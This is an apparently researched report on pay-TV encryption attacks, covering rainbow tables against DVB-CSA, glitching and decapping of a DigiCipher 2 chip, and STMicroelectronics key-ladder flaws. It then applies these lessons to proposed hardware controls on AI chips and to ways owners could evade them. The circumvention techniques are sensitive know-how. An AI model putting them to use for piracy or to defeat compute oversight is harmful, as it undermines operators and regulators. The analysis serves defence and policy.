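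A 48-bit key has about 281 trillion possible values. The graphics card in their calculations could test about 4 million a second, so trying them all would take about 2.2 years. By then the station would have changed the control word millions of times.

Tews and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by doing most of the work in advance. For their method, the attacker must already know the unencrypted content of a piece of the broadcast. Many stations padded their video with packets full of zeros. While the key is unchanged, the cipher scrambles identical packets in the same way, so the padding shows up as repeats.

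The attacker then needs a way to look up which key turns a packet of zeros into the scrambled packet in the broadcast. A complete list of keys and results would be enormous. A rainbow table saves space by linking keys into chains and storing only the ends. In a toy version with two-digit keys, one chain might be

12 → 85 → 31 → 70

Each arrow means encrypting a packet of zeros with the key on the left and turning the result into another key. The table stores only 12 and 70. Suppose the encrypted packet in the broadcast converts to 31. The attacker continues the chain from 31, reaches 70 and finds it in the table. They then rebuild the chain from 12 and find that 85 comes just before 31, so 85 is probably the control word.

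For the real cipher, Tews and colleagues proposed two tables, each with about 275 billion chains of 2,000 keys. The tables would fill 6 terabytes and find about 93% of control words. A single graphics card would need almost nine years to make them, but a hundred cards could do it in about a month. Looking up one control word would require up to 4,000 disk reads. Six hard disks, each doing 100 reads a second, could finish in about seven seconds, just within the control word's lifetime.

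Changing the control word every ten seconds does little to stop this attack, because the same tables work for every control word on every station that uses the cipher in this way. The attacker does years of computation once to build the tables, and can then find each new control word in only a few seconds.

The seven-second figure is a calculation, since Tews and colleagues didn't report building the full tables. They built one table of about 100 gigabytes, which they expected to cover about 5.4% of keys. When they tried it on 23,419 random keys, it found 1,057, or 4.5%. This is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show anyone using it to watch television.

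The attack also depends on the program being broadcast. An interview in front of a still background produces plenty of padding, but an old, scratched film produces almost none, so the picture would cut out at times. Tews and colleagues thought the cipher might still be adequate for television, because few people want to watch a film with gaps, but not for confidential data. They also pointed out that the attack can't produce pirate cards. A pirate with one paid subscription could already get every control word from a genuine card, without gaps or tables, so the attack probably had little effect on ordinary pay-TV piracy.

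The attack was a greater threat to broadcasters that rarely changed their keys. Some transmissions used BISS, a simple system in which someone types a fixed key into the receiver. An attacker willing to wait 30 minutes for such a key would need only 120 gigabytes of tables.

Stations could block the attack without replacing any receivers. The receiver already checks each packet's header to see whether it is scrambled, so the station could send the packets of zeros unscrambled. The attacker would then have nothing to look up, unless the video contained some other packet that repeated often. Using all 64 bits of the key would make a search 65,536 times harder, but Tews and colleagues warned that some existing equipment might reject keys without the checksums.

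Later ciphers removed the weakness by using longer keys. ETSI's *Support for use of the DVB Scrambling Algorithm version 3* (2014) describes DVB's replacement, CSA3, which has a 128-bit control word and combines a variant of AES with a secret cipher. If all 128 bits are unpredictable, there are 2⁸⁰ times as many possible keys as before, far too many for a search or a rainbow table. EBU's *BISS2* (2018) also moved BISS to 128-bit keys and added a mode in which the keys change automatically during a broadcast. It called the original version's core components obsolete.

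Broadcasters were slow to switch. *Anomaly Detection in a Digital Video Broadcasting System Using Timed Automata* (2017) still describes the DVB control word as a 48-bit secret key, six years after the attack appeared. Cisco said that pirates had commercially hacked the original cipher and that the major studios required 128-bit encryption for ultra-high-definition programmes. Cisco was promoting CSA3, so it had an interest in making the old cipher sound insecure, but a studio's requirement would give operators a practical reason to upgrade.

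A stronger cipher makes it almost no harder to redistribute control words. Sending a 128-bit control word every ten seconds still takes only 12.8 bits a second. Farncombe made a related criticism of CSA3 in 2009, arguing that DVB was strengthening a cipher nobody had yet broken while pirates were sharing its keys.

DigiCipher 2's working keys are well protected against a direct search. A computer that could try every 56-bit key within 133 milliseconds would have to be about 19,000 times as fast as one that could try every 48-bit key within ten seconds. Gerlinsky thought finding working keys in real time was unrealistic.

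The category key is a better target because it lasts much longer. According to Gerlinsky, an attacker starting from the scrambled broadcast would have to find a working key, then the program key that produced it, and then the category key. If an operator kept its category key for a year, the attacker could complete all three searches in that time by testing about 7 billion keys a second. The attack would actually take more computation than this, because DigiCipher 2 runs DES several times when it decrypts its messages. Still, an operator that keeps the same category key for years gives up much of the protection of changing the working key every 133 milliseconds.

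### What Gerlinsky recovered

Gerlinsky read the keys from the chip, so he didn't have to search for them. The chip was the original version of DigiCipher 2's access control processor, which stores all the keys and does all the decryption. Its program includes a 1997 copyright notice, and some boxes containing the chip were 15 years old and still in service.

He first recovered the chip's program by removing the packaging, etching away some of the chip's layers and photographing its permanent memory, where the ones and zeros were visible as dots. He read only 105 of the 262,144 bits incorrectly. The processor was a 6502, the type used in the Apple II home computer, so he could analyse and simulate the program with existing tools.

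The program contained some fixed keys, which operators used for free previews, but not the seed, category or program keys. The chip kept these three only in battery-backed memory, which loses its contents if the power fails. Even the fixed keys didn't decrypt a preview channel at first, because the chip's version of DES gave different results from standard DES.

Gerlinsky then lowered the chip's supply voltage for an instant, which caused the processor to get an instruction wrong. If he timed the drop correctly, the processor would start running code he had sent it as an ordinary message. The first success took hours, but afterwards he could repeat it within minutes or even seconds. This let him read most of the chip's memory and run experiments on its decryption circuits.

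These experiments explained the odd results. General Instrument had added a circuit that flipped certain bits of the key, with a different pattern for each of the 23 blocks in a packet. Gerlinsky guessed that the change would be this simple, and his computer found all 23 patterns in a couple of days. He later noticed a regularity that would have cut the search to less than a second. A second circuit could alter the data in 255 different ways, and he worked those out too.

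Finally, he took the chip out of a subscribed box while keeping its memory powered. He recovered the keys from the first such chip he tried. From then on he could calculate the working keys for any of the operator's channels. He wrote a software decoder that worked on both satellite and cable, including pay-per-view.

DigiCipher 2 sends the same category key to every box with any subscription, and the chip's program checks whether the customer has paid for a particular channel. Gerlinsky's decoder could leave out that check, so one cheap subscription was enough to open every channel. CryptoFirewall's separate keys for each channel or package were meant to prevent this.

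The work didn't cost much. Used boxes were about $20 each, and Gerlinsky used up only two or three chips for the photographs and three or four while learning to disturb the voltage. His microscope, camera and related equipment cost $10,000, but he thought a microscope for $1,000 to $2,000, or less, would have given good results. He did most of the work over about two years, a few weeks at a time, so his skill and time were probably worth more than everything he bought.

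### Strengths and weaknesses

Gerlinsky was impressed by the design, which was stronger than he had expected. He listed these strengths:

| Feature | Benefit |
|---|---|
| One chip handles the keys and decrypts the picture | Pirates can't tap a link to get the keys |
| The working key changes every 133 milliseconds | Keys are harder to share and to find by computation |
| The keys are only in battery-backed memory | Many ways of opening the chip would erase them |
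| The seed keys seem to be impossible to overwrite, and the factory set-up program seems to be inaccessible | Pirates can't easily turn one box into a copy of another |
| Reading certain addresses in the middle of the keys makes the chip stop or restart | A fault that makes the chip output its memory in order won't reveal a whole key |
| The chip uses its own internal clock | An attacker can't interfere with the clock signal, and voltage attacks are harder to time |
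| The program is in permanent memory | Pirates have nowhere to install a lasting change |
| The operator addresses EMMs to individual boxes, not groups | Pirates need the keys of a box with a current subscription |

He found no glaring bugs in the software either. The operator sends each box's subscription details in four linked messages that rely on three secret keys. If somebody alters any of the messages, the chip erases all its subscription rights. This would have stopped the kind of forgery that Phoenix used against Sky's cards.

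Most of the weaknesses he listed concern the chip's resistance to physical attack. The technology was almost 20 years old, and the packaging was easy to work with by modern standards. The chip was vulnerable to voltage changes and would run code from memory meant only for data. The modifications to DES were simple enough to guess.

The remaining weakness, which he also counted as a strength, was that the operator couldn't update the chip's program. Without updates, pirates can't install permanent changes, but the operator can't respond to them with new code, which NDS and DISH did. Fixed code looks like the better choice until someone breaks the chip, after which the operator has few options.

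General Instrument had provided two other ways to respond. One was the circuit that altered the data. Gerlinsky had never seen an operator use it and presumed operators were saving it to use against pirate devices. It might have delayed a pirate who hadn't noticed it, but Gerlinsky had already worked out all its settings.

The other was an upgrade slot called TVpass, which would have let operators add a new security card without replacing the whole box. Gerlinsky says that nobody ever used the slot because the system stayed secure, and that manufacturers left it out of newer boxes. Leaving it out presumably saved money but removed a relatively cheap way to recover from a breach.

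If a category key leaked, the operator could change it. But pirates who had the seed keys of a subscribed box could decrypt that box's messages and get the new category key too. The operator would then have to find the box and stop renewing it. The leaked category key wouldn't help identify the box, since every subscribed box has the same one.

The unused slot and the unused circuit are fairly good evidence that operators never faced serious piracy of DigiCipher 2. Gerlinsky said only that the system had remained secure as far as he knew. The analyst Mike Paxton told Scientific American in 2009 that cable companies had largely stopped using smart cards and that this had reduced theft, while satellite was "a different story". He was talking about the cable industry in general, not DigiCipher 2, and cable companies also have an advantage over satellite companies because they can disconnect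 a home from the network.

Gerlinsky's study also shows that a system can go for years without a pirate market even though one skilled person with modest equipment can break it. The same chip would have been harder to analyse twenty years earlier, so its design probably explains part of the lack of piracy. Pirates may also have preferred easier targets, since DISH's cards were vulnerable for much of this period and pirates could sell them to customers across the United States. Gerlinsky didn't know whether General Instrument's newer chips had better security or were just cheaper to make.

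## Moving secrets from the card into the receiver's chip

DigiCipher 2 kept its keys and decryption in one chip from the start. Suppliers that used removable cards moved towards the same arrangement in stages over about twenty years.

| Arrangement | What the card does | What the receiver does | What crosses the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card alone | Checks the subscriber's rights and works out the control word | Descrambles the picture | The readable control word |
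| Card and paired chip | The same, then encrypts the control word | Decrypts the control word inside the chip and descrambles the picture | The encrypted control word |
| No card | Nothing | Checks the rights, works out the control word and descrambles the picture | Nothing |

By 2002, several companies had designed systems that paired cards with receivers. The Next Platform's short history of the move to the receiver's chip, which promotes a Rambus product, gives a tidier sequence than the real one. In that account, cards had become hard to attack by 2010, so pirates turned to the link between card and receiver, suppliers responded with pairing keys, and attackers moved on to the receiver's chip.

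Without a card, pirates have no link between card and receiver to tap. They also lose a convenient target. Cards are cheap and easy to mail, and they work outside the receiver, so DISH's pirates could run several subscribed cards from one server. With a cardless receiver, pirates have to get the control words out of the descrambling chip.

But the operator can no longer fix a breach by posting out new cards. Farncombe, a consultancy, preferred cards for one-way networks for this reason, according to Advanced Television's *Cardless way ahead?* (2009). Farncombe also warned that cardless systems were at risk from "perfect cloning", which presumably means making a copy that behaves exactly like a genuine receiver, so that any message that keeps the genuine receiver working also keeps the copy working.

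### Nagra's on-chip block

Nagra began moving part of its security into receiver chips in 2002, when its large customers still relied on cards. It designed a block of circuits called NOCS (Nagra on-chip security). Nagra's *NASC/NOCS* explains that the company gives chipmakers a netlist, which lists a circuit's components and how they connect. The chipmaker builds the circuit into its own chip, and Nagra tests the chip before certifying it.

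Nagra has a second certification for receiver manufacturers, which covers areas such as the start-up software and how the receiver downloads updates. Nagra says the certification is needed because manufacturers vary in quality and a weak receiver could otherwise reach the market.

At one point Nagra counted more than 30 certified chips, from makers including Broadcom, HiSilicon and STMicroelectronics, and more than 30 million in use. Nagra says it can configure the block differently for different customers after the receivers are in use. This would limit how far a breach spreads, provided the settings change something the attacker depends on.

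The block is only part of the receiver's chip. The chipmaker designs the rest, which runs the menus, the internet connection and much else. A card's chip does much less, so moving secrets into the receiver puts them next to far more software that might contain mistakes.

### The STMicroelectronics chips

Security Explorations, a Polish company founded by Adam Gowdiak, found mistakes of this kind in receivers for the Polish satellite service N. Advanced Digital Broadcast made the receivers with chips from STMicroelectronics. The Norwegian company Conax supplied the conditional access system, which paired each card with a chip.

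Security Explorations wanted to know whether connecting such receivers to the internet put their owners at risk. The work took about a year and a half, not counting breaks. In January 2012 the company reported its findings to the businesses involved, and in May Gowdiak presented them at a conference in Amsterdam.

The researchers obtained readable control words from two chips, the STi7100 and the STi7111, and extracted the pairing key from the STi7111. They then sent control words from one receiver to another over a network, although pairing was supposed to make such sharing useless.

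Security Explorations attacked the STi7111 chip using only software, without having to open it. *The Origin and Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in ST Chipsets* (2019) compares the chip with four requirements in ETSI's 2010 key ladder specification. The chip fully met only one, that the ladder and its keys be on a single piece of silicon. The main processor couldn't read the keys, but a smaller processor on the same chip had access that ETSI's rules would have forbidden. Software running on that processor could use the ladder in ways ETSI didn't allow and read control words that it should only have been able to write.

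The chip's datasheet dates from 2007, so its designers could not have followed a specification published three years later. Security Explorations considered several explanations for the flaws, including that STMicroelectronics had built the ladder as separate operations that software could combine, whereas ETSI described a single sealed sequence. The researchers say STMicroelectronics told them at a meeting in Paris that its engineers had concentrated on physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's power supply, and had not considered an attack by software alone.

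STMicroelectronics refused to say which of its products had the flaws. It had shipped 541 million decoder chips by 2008, according to a company presentation that Security Explorations cites, but nobody outside the company knows how many were vulnerable. In February 2019 the researchers asked more than 20 operators and suppliers whether the flaws had affected them. AT&T replied that DirecTV didn't use these chips. Irdeto said it couldn't discuss another company's products, and most of the others didn't reply.

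Security Explorations assumed that the companies that stayed silent were probably affected. This is a weak inference, because the researchers wrote mostly to press offices and waited only two weeks for replies. They demonstrated the attack only against Conax's system. They argued that Nagra's system would also fail on a vulnerable STMicroelectronics chip, but they did not test it.

That same month, Gowdiak (2019) published *Details of a vulnerability in STMicroelectronics' chipset*, which described a third flaw in the STi7111. The flaw exposed both the pairing key and the control words, even on a version of the chip that was immune to the 2012 attacks. Gowdiak believed that the flaw came from the chip's design and that STMicroelectronics probably couldn't fix it. The company had announced in 2016 that it was leaving the receiver-chip business, but it was still producing the STi7111 in volume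 in April 2018.

### What happened to the receivers

In 2012 the researchers first got into the receivers through a flaw in a website that the receivers trusted. They reported the flaw on 3 January, and by 12 January the attack no longer worked, but the vulnerable chips stayed in people's homes for years.

By 2018 the operator was called NC+. In *Regarding liabilities in SW / HW*, Gowdiak (2018) counted four NC+ receiver models with the flawed chips. NC+ was encouraging customers to exchange old receivers for new ones, but charged a monthly fee. It told Security Explorations that the exchange was meant to make the broadcast signal more secure, as its contracts with content providers required. It would not say how many receivers it had replaced, and it didn't answer when the researchers asked why customers should pay.

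NC+ never made the exchange compulsory, according to Security Explorations' *Exploitation Framework for STMicroelectronics DVB chipsets* (2022). Prepaid customers owned some of the receivers, which must have made those harder to take back. In June 2018, Security Explorations' *NC+ SAT TV Platform* (2018) reported that NC+ was still offering models with the flawed chips. The researchers had broken into two of these models again, using new software flaws, and confirmed that the chip flaws from 2012 were still there.

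Security Explorations was selling this research, so it had an interest in showing that the problem was still serious. But its working access to the receivers is evidence, independent of its opinion, that the old flaws remained.

The evidence that pirates used the flaws is much weaker. In 2012 the operator said its service had not been abused. Nagra wrote in 2016 that mistakes by chipmakers had left some older systems open to control-word redistribution, but it didn't name the chips or describe an actual case.

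NC+ had one possible defence that didn't involve new receivers. The attack published in 2019 took about 12 minutes on one receiver and 5 on another, so the operator could in principle change each pairing key before an attacker finished finding it. Security Explorations worked out what this would take. Each receiver needs its own message of at least 128 bytes, which comes to 128 megabytes for a million subscribers. Sending that much every eight minutes takes

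128 megabytes ÷ 480 seconds ≈ 0.27 megabytes a second

or about 2 megabits a second, all day. This is a small part of a satellite signal that carries 38 megabits a second, but ten million subscribers would need more than half of it, and a faster attack would require more still. In practice, the researchers saw no change in their own receivers' pairing keys between June and December 2018.

In October 2023, Polish media reported that the operator, now called Canal+, had permanently shut off video on demand on one of the receivers with the third flaw, and on some other models, to improve security, according to Security Explorations' *Microsoft PlayReady*. The shutdown followed a separate breach of the software that protected on-demand films, so it doesn't show that the operator had to act because of the broadcast keys.

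### Keys that leak through power use and timing

Careful programming would not have protected the keys from every attack. A chip's power consumption, timing and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it is processing. An attacker who records these variations over many decryptions can use statistics to work out the key. Rambus warned in 2015 that attackers could do this to receiver chips with inexpensive equipment, using a coil of wire as the antenna.

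Rambus agreed that cutting into a large receiver chip to read its keys was difficult, but argued that an attacker didn't need to unless the designers had specifically protected the chip against measurement. It said protection varied greatly between receivers, but gave no figures for the cost of an attack or the number of vulnerable models.

With the warning, Rambus was also advertising CryptoFirewall, which it had been supplying to chipmakers. In this version, a separate circuit in the receiver's chip has its own keys and helps calculate the control word. The card supplies only part of what the chip needs, so tapping the link between card and receiver yields nothing usable, and the receiver doesn't need a pairing key. This removes the secret that Rambus said was leaking but puts a new secret in the circuit's own memory. The design is better only if the new circuit leaks less than the old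 one, as Rambus said it did.

The physics is undisputed, and Gerlinsky's voltage attack on DigiCipher 2 shows that a receiver chip can be vulnerable to attacks with cheap electrical equipment. Rambus's note is weaker evidence that pirates were already using such attacks on a large scale.

### The argument over cardless systems

Cardless systems first became common on networks where piracy was less of a threat. Nagra traces them to a British service that began delivering television over telephone lines in 1999. These networks were closed, and their operators tended to have fewer subscribers and less exclusive programming than satellite companies. The systems often relied on software alone. Satellite operators in poorer countries later adopted similar systems because they were cheap.

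White-box cryptography hides a key in software by mixing it into the calculation, so that someone who can see the whole program can't easily pick it out. Suppliers may also give receivers different versions of the program, so that an attack on one doesn't immediately work on the rest.

Copyright and Technology's *New Study on the Changing Face of Video Content Security* (2012) says many people considered these methods as strong as hardware. In a reply to a reader, its author wrote that there was not enough experience to tell. The reader, Andre, thought software had the advantage after a breach because an operator could update it over the air within minutes, while developing and posting new cards would take at least two weeks by Andre's estimate. But Andre wondered how a supplier could guarantee software that shared a processor and memory with everything else on a cheap receiver.

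In 2016, Nagra argued that updates to its competitors' cardless systems would control piracy only for a time, because an operator under attack would need a new update every few months and would eventually fall behind. It also thought the updates could use too much bandwidth. That seems unlikely if every receiver gets the same program, since sending 20 megabytes at one megabit a second takes less than three minutes. Sending a hundred different versions would take about four and a half hours, and the operator would have to repeat them for receivers that were switched off.

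Nagra quoted Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, who thought hidden software should protect content only if the system was "planned to fail" and easy to replace. Nagra used this to argue for hardware, but it supports software at least as well, because software is the easiest part of a receiver to replace.

Nagra's strongest argument was that the chip descrambles the picture, so an attacker who breaks it can get the control words whatever else the operator changes. Usually the operator's only remedy is to replace the receivers, because an ordinary new card would deliver fresh control words to the same leaking chip. The Polish receivers are a good example, since they had cards all along.

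Nagra proposed a different fallback, in which the receiver sends the scrambled broadcast to a replaceable card that descrambles it, so the broken chip never handles a control word. Nagra said it was the only company offering this. The operator would have to send cards to everyone with the vulnerable chip and stop supporting descrambling on that chip.

In a paper sponsored by the cardless supplier Verimatrix, Farncombe also wanted cardless receivers to have a card slot. TV Technology's *Cardless security comes of age for one-way broadcast* reports that the slot would let the operator send out ordinary cards if pirates made a perfect clone. Farncombe now accepted cardless systems on one-way networks if the operator was small or had little exclusive programming. It also accepted them where broadband was fast, because pirates there could copy the decoded picture whatever system the operator used.

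Farncombe's view has changed since 2009, which may be partly due to its clients or to the spread of broadband. Farncombe took the risk of cloning seriously throughout.

According to TV Technology, Conax, whose pairing the Polish researchers had defeated, still argued that cards were better for premium services. In Digital TV Europe's *Securing the future of pay TV*, Nagra likened using the public ETSI key ladder to giving every lock the same key. The comparison is misleading because each chip has its own root key, although a fault in the shared design could expose many chips.

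Nagra was never opposed to all cardless systems. Digital TV News' *Cardless CAS in cable networks to grow 300% from 2012 to 2017* quotes an analyst who named it as a leading supplier of them in markets where customers paid little, and who said NDS, by then part of Cisco, had shipped the most cardless units to the American operator Cablevision.

In 2016 Nagra said that satellite and cable operators using cardless systems mostly had fewer than 200,000 subscribers. Larger operators have since adopted its own cardless systems. Nagravision's *Cardless Solution* reports more than 60 million cardless devices at over 65 television providers, and more than 25 million subscribers at large satellite operators. The system can use the NOCS block or a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip that runs ordinary software. Nagra had warned in 2016 that such areas were easier to attack than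 fixed circuits. Nagravision still sells cards, which it calls "the ultimate in content protection".

These figures show that large operators and film studios now accept cardless systems. They don't show that the systems are as hard to break as cards, because an operator may reasonably accept more risk to save money, especially if most pirates now stream the video.

### What recovery costs

How much risk an operator should accept depends partly on the cost of recovering. Suppose an operator has a million subscribers. Farncombe estimated that replacing receivers costs at least $25 per user. The other prices here are assumptions, although DirecTV's cards cost less than $10 each in 2002.

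| What the operator replaces | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The receivers' software | $500,000 for each update | $0.5 million |
| Every card | $6 for the card and $2 for postage and support | $8 million |
| Every receiver | $25 | $25 million |

Software is the cheapest part to replace, but an operator that has to send four updates a year will spend as much in four years as a card swap would cost. Updates also can't repair a fault in the chip's circuits. They can only block an attacker's routes to the fault, and in Poland the researchers found another route.

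The table leaves out what the operator saves by not issuing cards in the first place. Let p be the chance, during the receivers' lifetime, of a breach that new cards would fix but new software wouldn't. If a card slot adds $1 to each receiver, the expected costs in millions of dollars are

cards from the start: 1 + 6 + 8p

no cards and no slot: 25p

no cards but an empty slot: 1 + 8p

| Chance of such a breach | Cards from the start | No cards, no slot | No cards, empty slot |
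|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.8 million | $2.5 million | $1.8 million |
| 50% | $11 million | $12.5 million | $5 million |

With these prices, the empty slot pays for itself if p is above about 6%. Issuing cards from the start is cheaper than having neither cards nor a slot only if p is above about 41%. However, the formulas use the same p for all three designs, while Nagra and Conax would say a breach is more likely without cards. No public figures settle this. A supplier would also have to keep developing a good card that it might never sell, and Nagra doubted that its smaller competitors would do so.

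If every receiver has the same chip, a fault in that chip costs the operator $25 million under all three designs, unless the operator can use a card that descrambles the picture. An operator that buys several kinds of chip has to replace only the receivers with the faulty one, which costs less than a full card swap if fewer than 32% of the receivers have that chip. But using more kinds of chip also gives pirates more chances to find a weak one.

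The operator can also replace vulnerable receivers slowly, and has good reason to if it sees little piracy. If each subscriber pays $20 a month, annual revenue is $240 million. Piracy that takes 5% of it, as Sky's clones once did, costs $12 million a year, so replacing every receiver pays for itself in about two years. If piracy takes only 1%, replacement takes more than ten years to pay for itself, and many of the receivers will have worn out by then anyway. NC+ may have made a similar calculation.

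Rambus recommended introducing better-protected receivers early, so that fewer old ones would be left to replace later. This spreads the cost, but it may not reduce redistribution much until the operator stops serving the last vulnerable model.

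## Proposed limits on AI chips that use the same features

American export rules restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers have taken some there anyway. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told reporters there was "no evidence" of this, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

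Hardware-enabled mechanisms would build some of the checking into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chip security has mostly protected a device's user from outsiders, but here, as in pay-TV, the user may be the attacker.

### What the limits are meant to do

A location check would show whether a chip is still in a permitted country. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the reply took. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so the chip's distance from the server can't be more than

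300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Measurements from several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

Real signals take longer because of indirect routes and congestion. A regulator can allow for these delays to get a more precise estimate, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner with a fast private line could then make a chip seem closer than it is. Slowing the reply doesn't help a smuggler much, because the regulator can assume a chip is in a forbidden location unless its timing rules that out.

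The check also works only if the owner cannot read the private key. Otherwise a computer in Singapore could act like a cloned pay-TV card, using a copy of the key to answer the challenges while the real chip worked in Shanghai.

Limits on how chips connect are meant to hinder training of the largest models, which takes thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed, while still allowing smaller jobs. In one version, the manufacturer groups chips into fixed sets, and chips can exchange data quickly only with others in their set. In another, each chip checks the identity of any chip it connects to and accepts only a certain number, which a regulator can raise or lower. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all the data that leaves the chips, so that whoever hands out the keys controls how many can work together.

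Developers may also want to control where their models can run. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. If only approved chips could decrypt the weights, a developer could let a foreign data centre run a model without letting it copy the model or remove the model's safeguards.

The fourth kind of limit is a renewable licence, without which the chip slows down or stops.

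### A licence that runs out

O'Gara and colleagues describe such a licence, drawing on a 2024 design by the researcher James Petrie. It is a short digital message, unrelated to the licence that a government grants an exporter. It works like this:

1. The licence provider, such as a regulator, writes a message with the chip's device number, a licence number and an allowance of computing work. It signs the message with its private key.
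2. The chip checks the signature using the provider's public key, which it holds in memory that nobody can change.
3. The chip checks that the device number is its own and that the licence number is higher than that of the last licence it used.
4. A meter inside the chip counts the work and deducts it from the allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner gives it a new licence.

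The signature stops owners from writing their own licences. The device number stops them from using one licence on many chips, and the licence number stops them from using it twice on the same chip.

Petrie suggested metering clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to count and give a good idea of how much computing the chip has done. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second completes about 5.2 quadrillion in 30 days, so a provider that wanted monthly renewals would allow about that many cycles per licence. The licence has no expiry date, so if the owner switches the chip off for a month, the remaining allowance is still available afterwards.

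Blocking the provider's messages would not keep a chip working, because its licence would expire, as DigiCipher 2's keys did. Bandwidth would not be much of an obstacle to frequent renewals. If a licence takes 100 bytes, sending monthly licences to 100,000 chips would take 10 megabytes a month. A better reason to avoid very short licences is that a failed renewal would interrupt the owner's work.

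The chip contains only a public key, so someone who opens it can't use what they find to write licences for other chips. This is a big improvement on VideoCrypt's shared secret. But if the provider's private key leaked, anyone who obtained it could write licences for every chip, and the provider could not change the matching public key without replacing the chips. ETSI's 2010 key ladder had much the same weakness. A practical design would presumably need spare keys, or several providers who all had to sign.

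Instead of attacking the licence, an owner could attack the meter or the circuit that slows the chip down. A voltage attack like Gerlinsky's on DigiCipher 2 might make an AI chip skip the licence check. O'Gara and colleagues say more research is needed on how owners could get around such restrictions on current chips.

### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design called flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. The manufacturer would seal the AI chip and all its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, along with a second, general-purpose chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor.

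Suppose a country has promised not to train any model using more than a certain number of calculations. With flexHEG, it could prove that a particular model complied as follows:

1. The guarantee processor beside each AI chip observes the chip's work and records how much it contributed to the training run.
2. The processors exchange their figures in signed and encrypted messages, so nobody outside can alter or read them.
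3. They add up the figures and sign a statement that the total was below the limit.
4. The other country checks the signatures. It learns that the model complied, but not the exact total or how the model works.

In this example the processors only report, but they could also enforce a rule, for instance by stopping a training run that reaches the limit. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together.

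The guarantee processor would need regular updates to its firmware, the basic software built into a device. If it went three months, say, without one, it would block the AI chip. The updates would let the rule-makers fix security faults and change the rules, and they could also adjust the interval.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secrets in both chips, including the key for signing statements. It could also blow many tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The circuit would have no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody could set it off remotely. DigiCipher 2's battery-backed memory gave similar but weaker protection, and Gerlinsky got past it.

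Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, because rival countries would not trust a secret one. Kuhn would have supported publishing the design, though Nagra probably would not have. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to be less secure and support only simpler rules. The enclosure is probably the hardest part, since they want it to withstand attacks by governments.

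### Matching the pay-TV features

The proposals have close counterparts to most of the pay-TV features. The matches in this table are inferences from how the designs work.

| Pay-TV feature | Counterpart for AI chips | Does the counterpart exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | A private key in each chip, which signs its messages | O'Gara and colleagues propose it for location checks. Nvidia already offers cryptographic checks of its chips |
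| Key ladder | A chip's own key unlocks the key to a model's weights | Petrie and colleagues propose restricting weights to approved devices. The two-step method is an inference |
| Pairing | A chip exchanges data only with approved chips | Proposed. Nvidia's H100 chip has some of the necessary encryption |
| Changing keys often | Licences that run out, and compulsory firmware updates | Proposed. Intel sells licences that unlock features of its chips |
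| Removable card | A security module that the owner can replace | An inference. FlexHEG seals its security processor in with the AI chip |

The key ladder would make weights much easier to distribute. Suppose 10,000 chips are approved to run a one-terabyte model. Encrypting the weights separately for each chip would produce 10,000 terabytes. A developer could instead encrypt them once with a model key, then encrypt that short key for each chip. At 256 bytes a chip, this would add about 2.6 megabytes. Pay-TV operators save bandwidth in the same way. But because all the approved chips share the model key, one leak exposes the model everywhere, and pay-TV systems have the same weakness.

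Encrypted weights are the closest match to scrambled television, because a chip without the right key can't run the model. A licence is less similar, because the chip only checks for it before doing work it could do without one.

Pairing chips with each other could complicate repairs, as pairing a card with a receiver does. AI chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and O'Gara and colleagues list replacing broken chips in a fixed set as an unsolved problem. They also warn that a few compromised chips could connect groups that are supposed to be separate. This risk resembles control-word redistribution.

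Some of the hardware for pairing already exists. The H100 can encrypt the data passing between it and its host computer, as part of a system that hides customers' data from whoever runs the machine. O'Gara and colleagues thought the direct links between chips would probably need encryption hardware too. According to Petrie and colleagues, Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this protection across several chips. Customers wanted the protection to keep their models from being stolen, so chipmakers may build much of what a limit on linked chips would need even if no new law requires it.

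There is less to report about replaceable security modules. FlexHEG can recover from faulty firmware with an update, but replacing its guarantee processor would mean opening the enclosure, which erases the keys. It is in effect like a pay-TV receiver with no replaceable smart card. A more natural place for a replaceable module would be a network card, which connects a server to the others in a data centre. O'Gara and colleagues count network cards among the hardware that could enforce limits, and Petrie and colleagues say Amazon is developing its own to encrypt all traffic between servers. Amazon's purpose is to protect data, and the idea of using such a card as pay-TV operators used smart cards is this report's inference. A network card could control only the data that passes through it.

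### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill, the Chip Security Act, deals only with location, at least at first. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The White House's AI Action Plan helped the bill that July, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarizes the Senate bill, which would give exporters of the chips it covers 180 days to add location verification. The Commerce Department would also spend up to a year studying further measures, including tamper protection and ways to verify what a chip is computing, and could then require some of them within another two years. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*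 from CSIS, an American policy institute.

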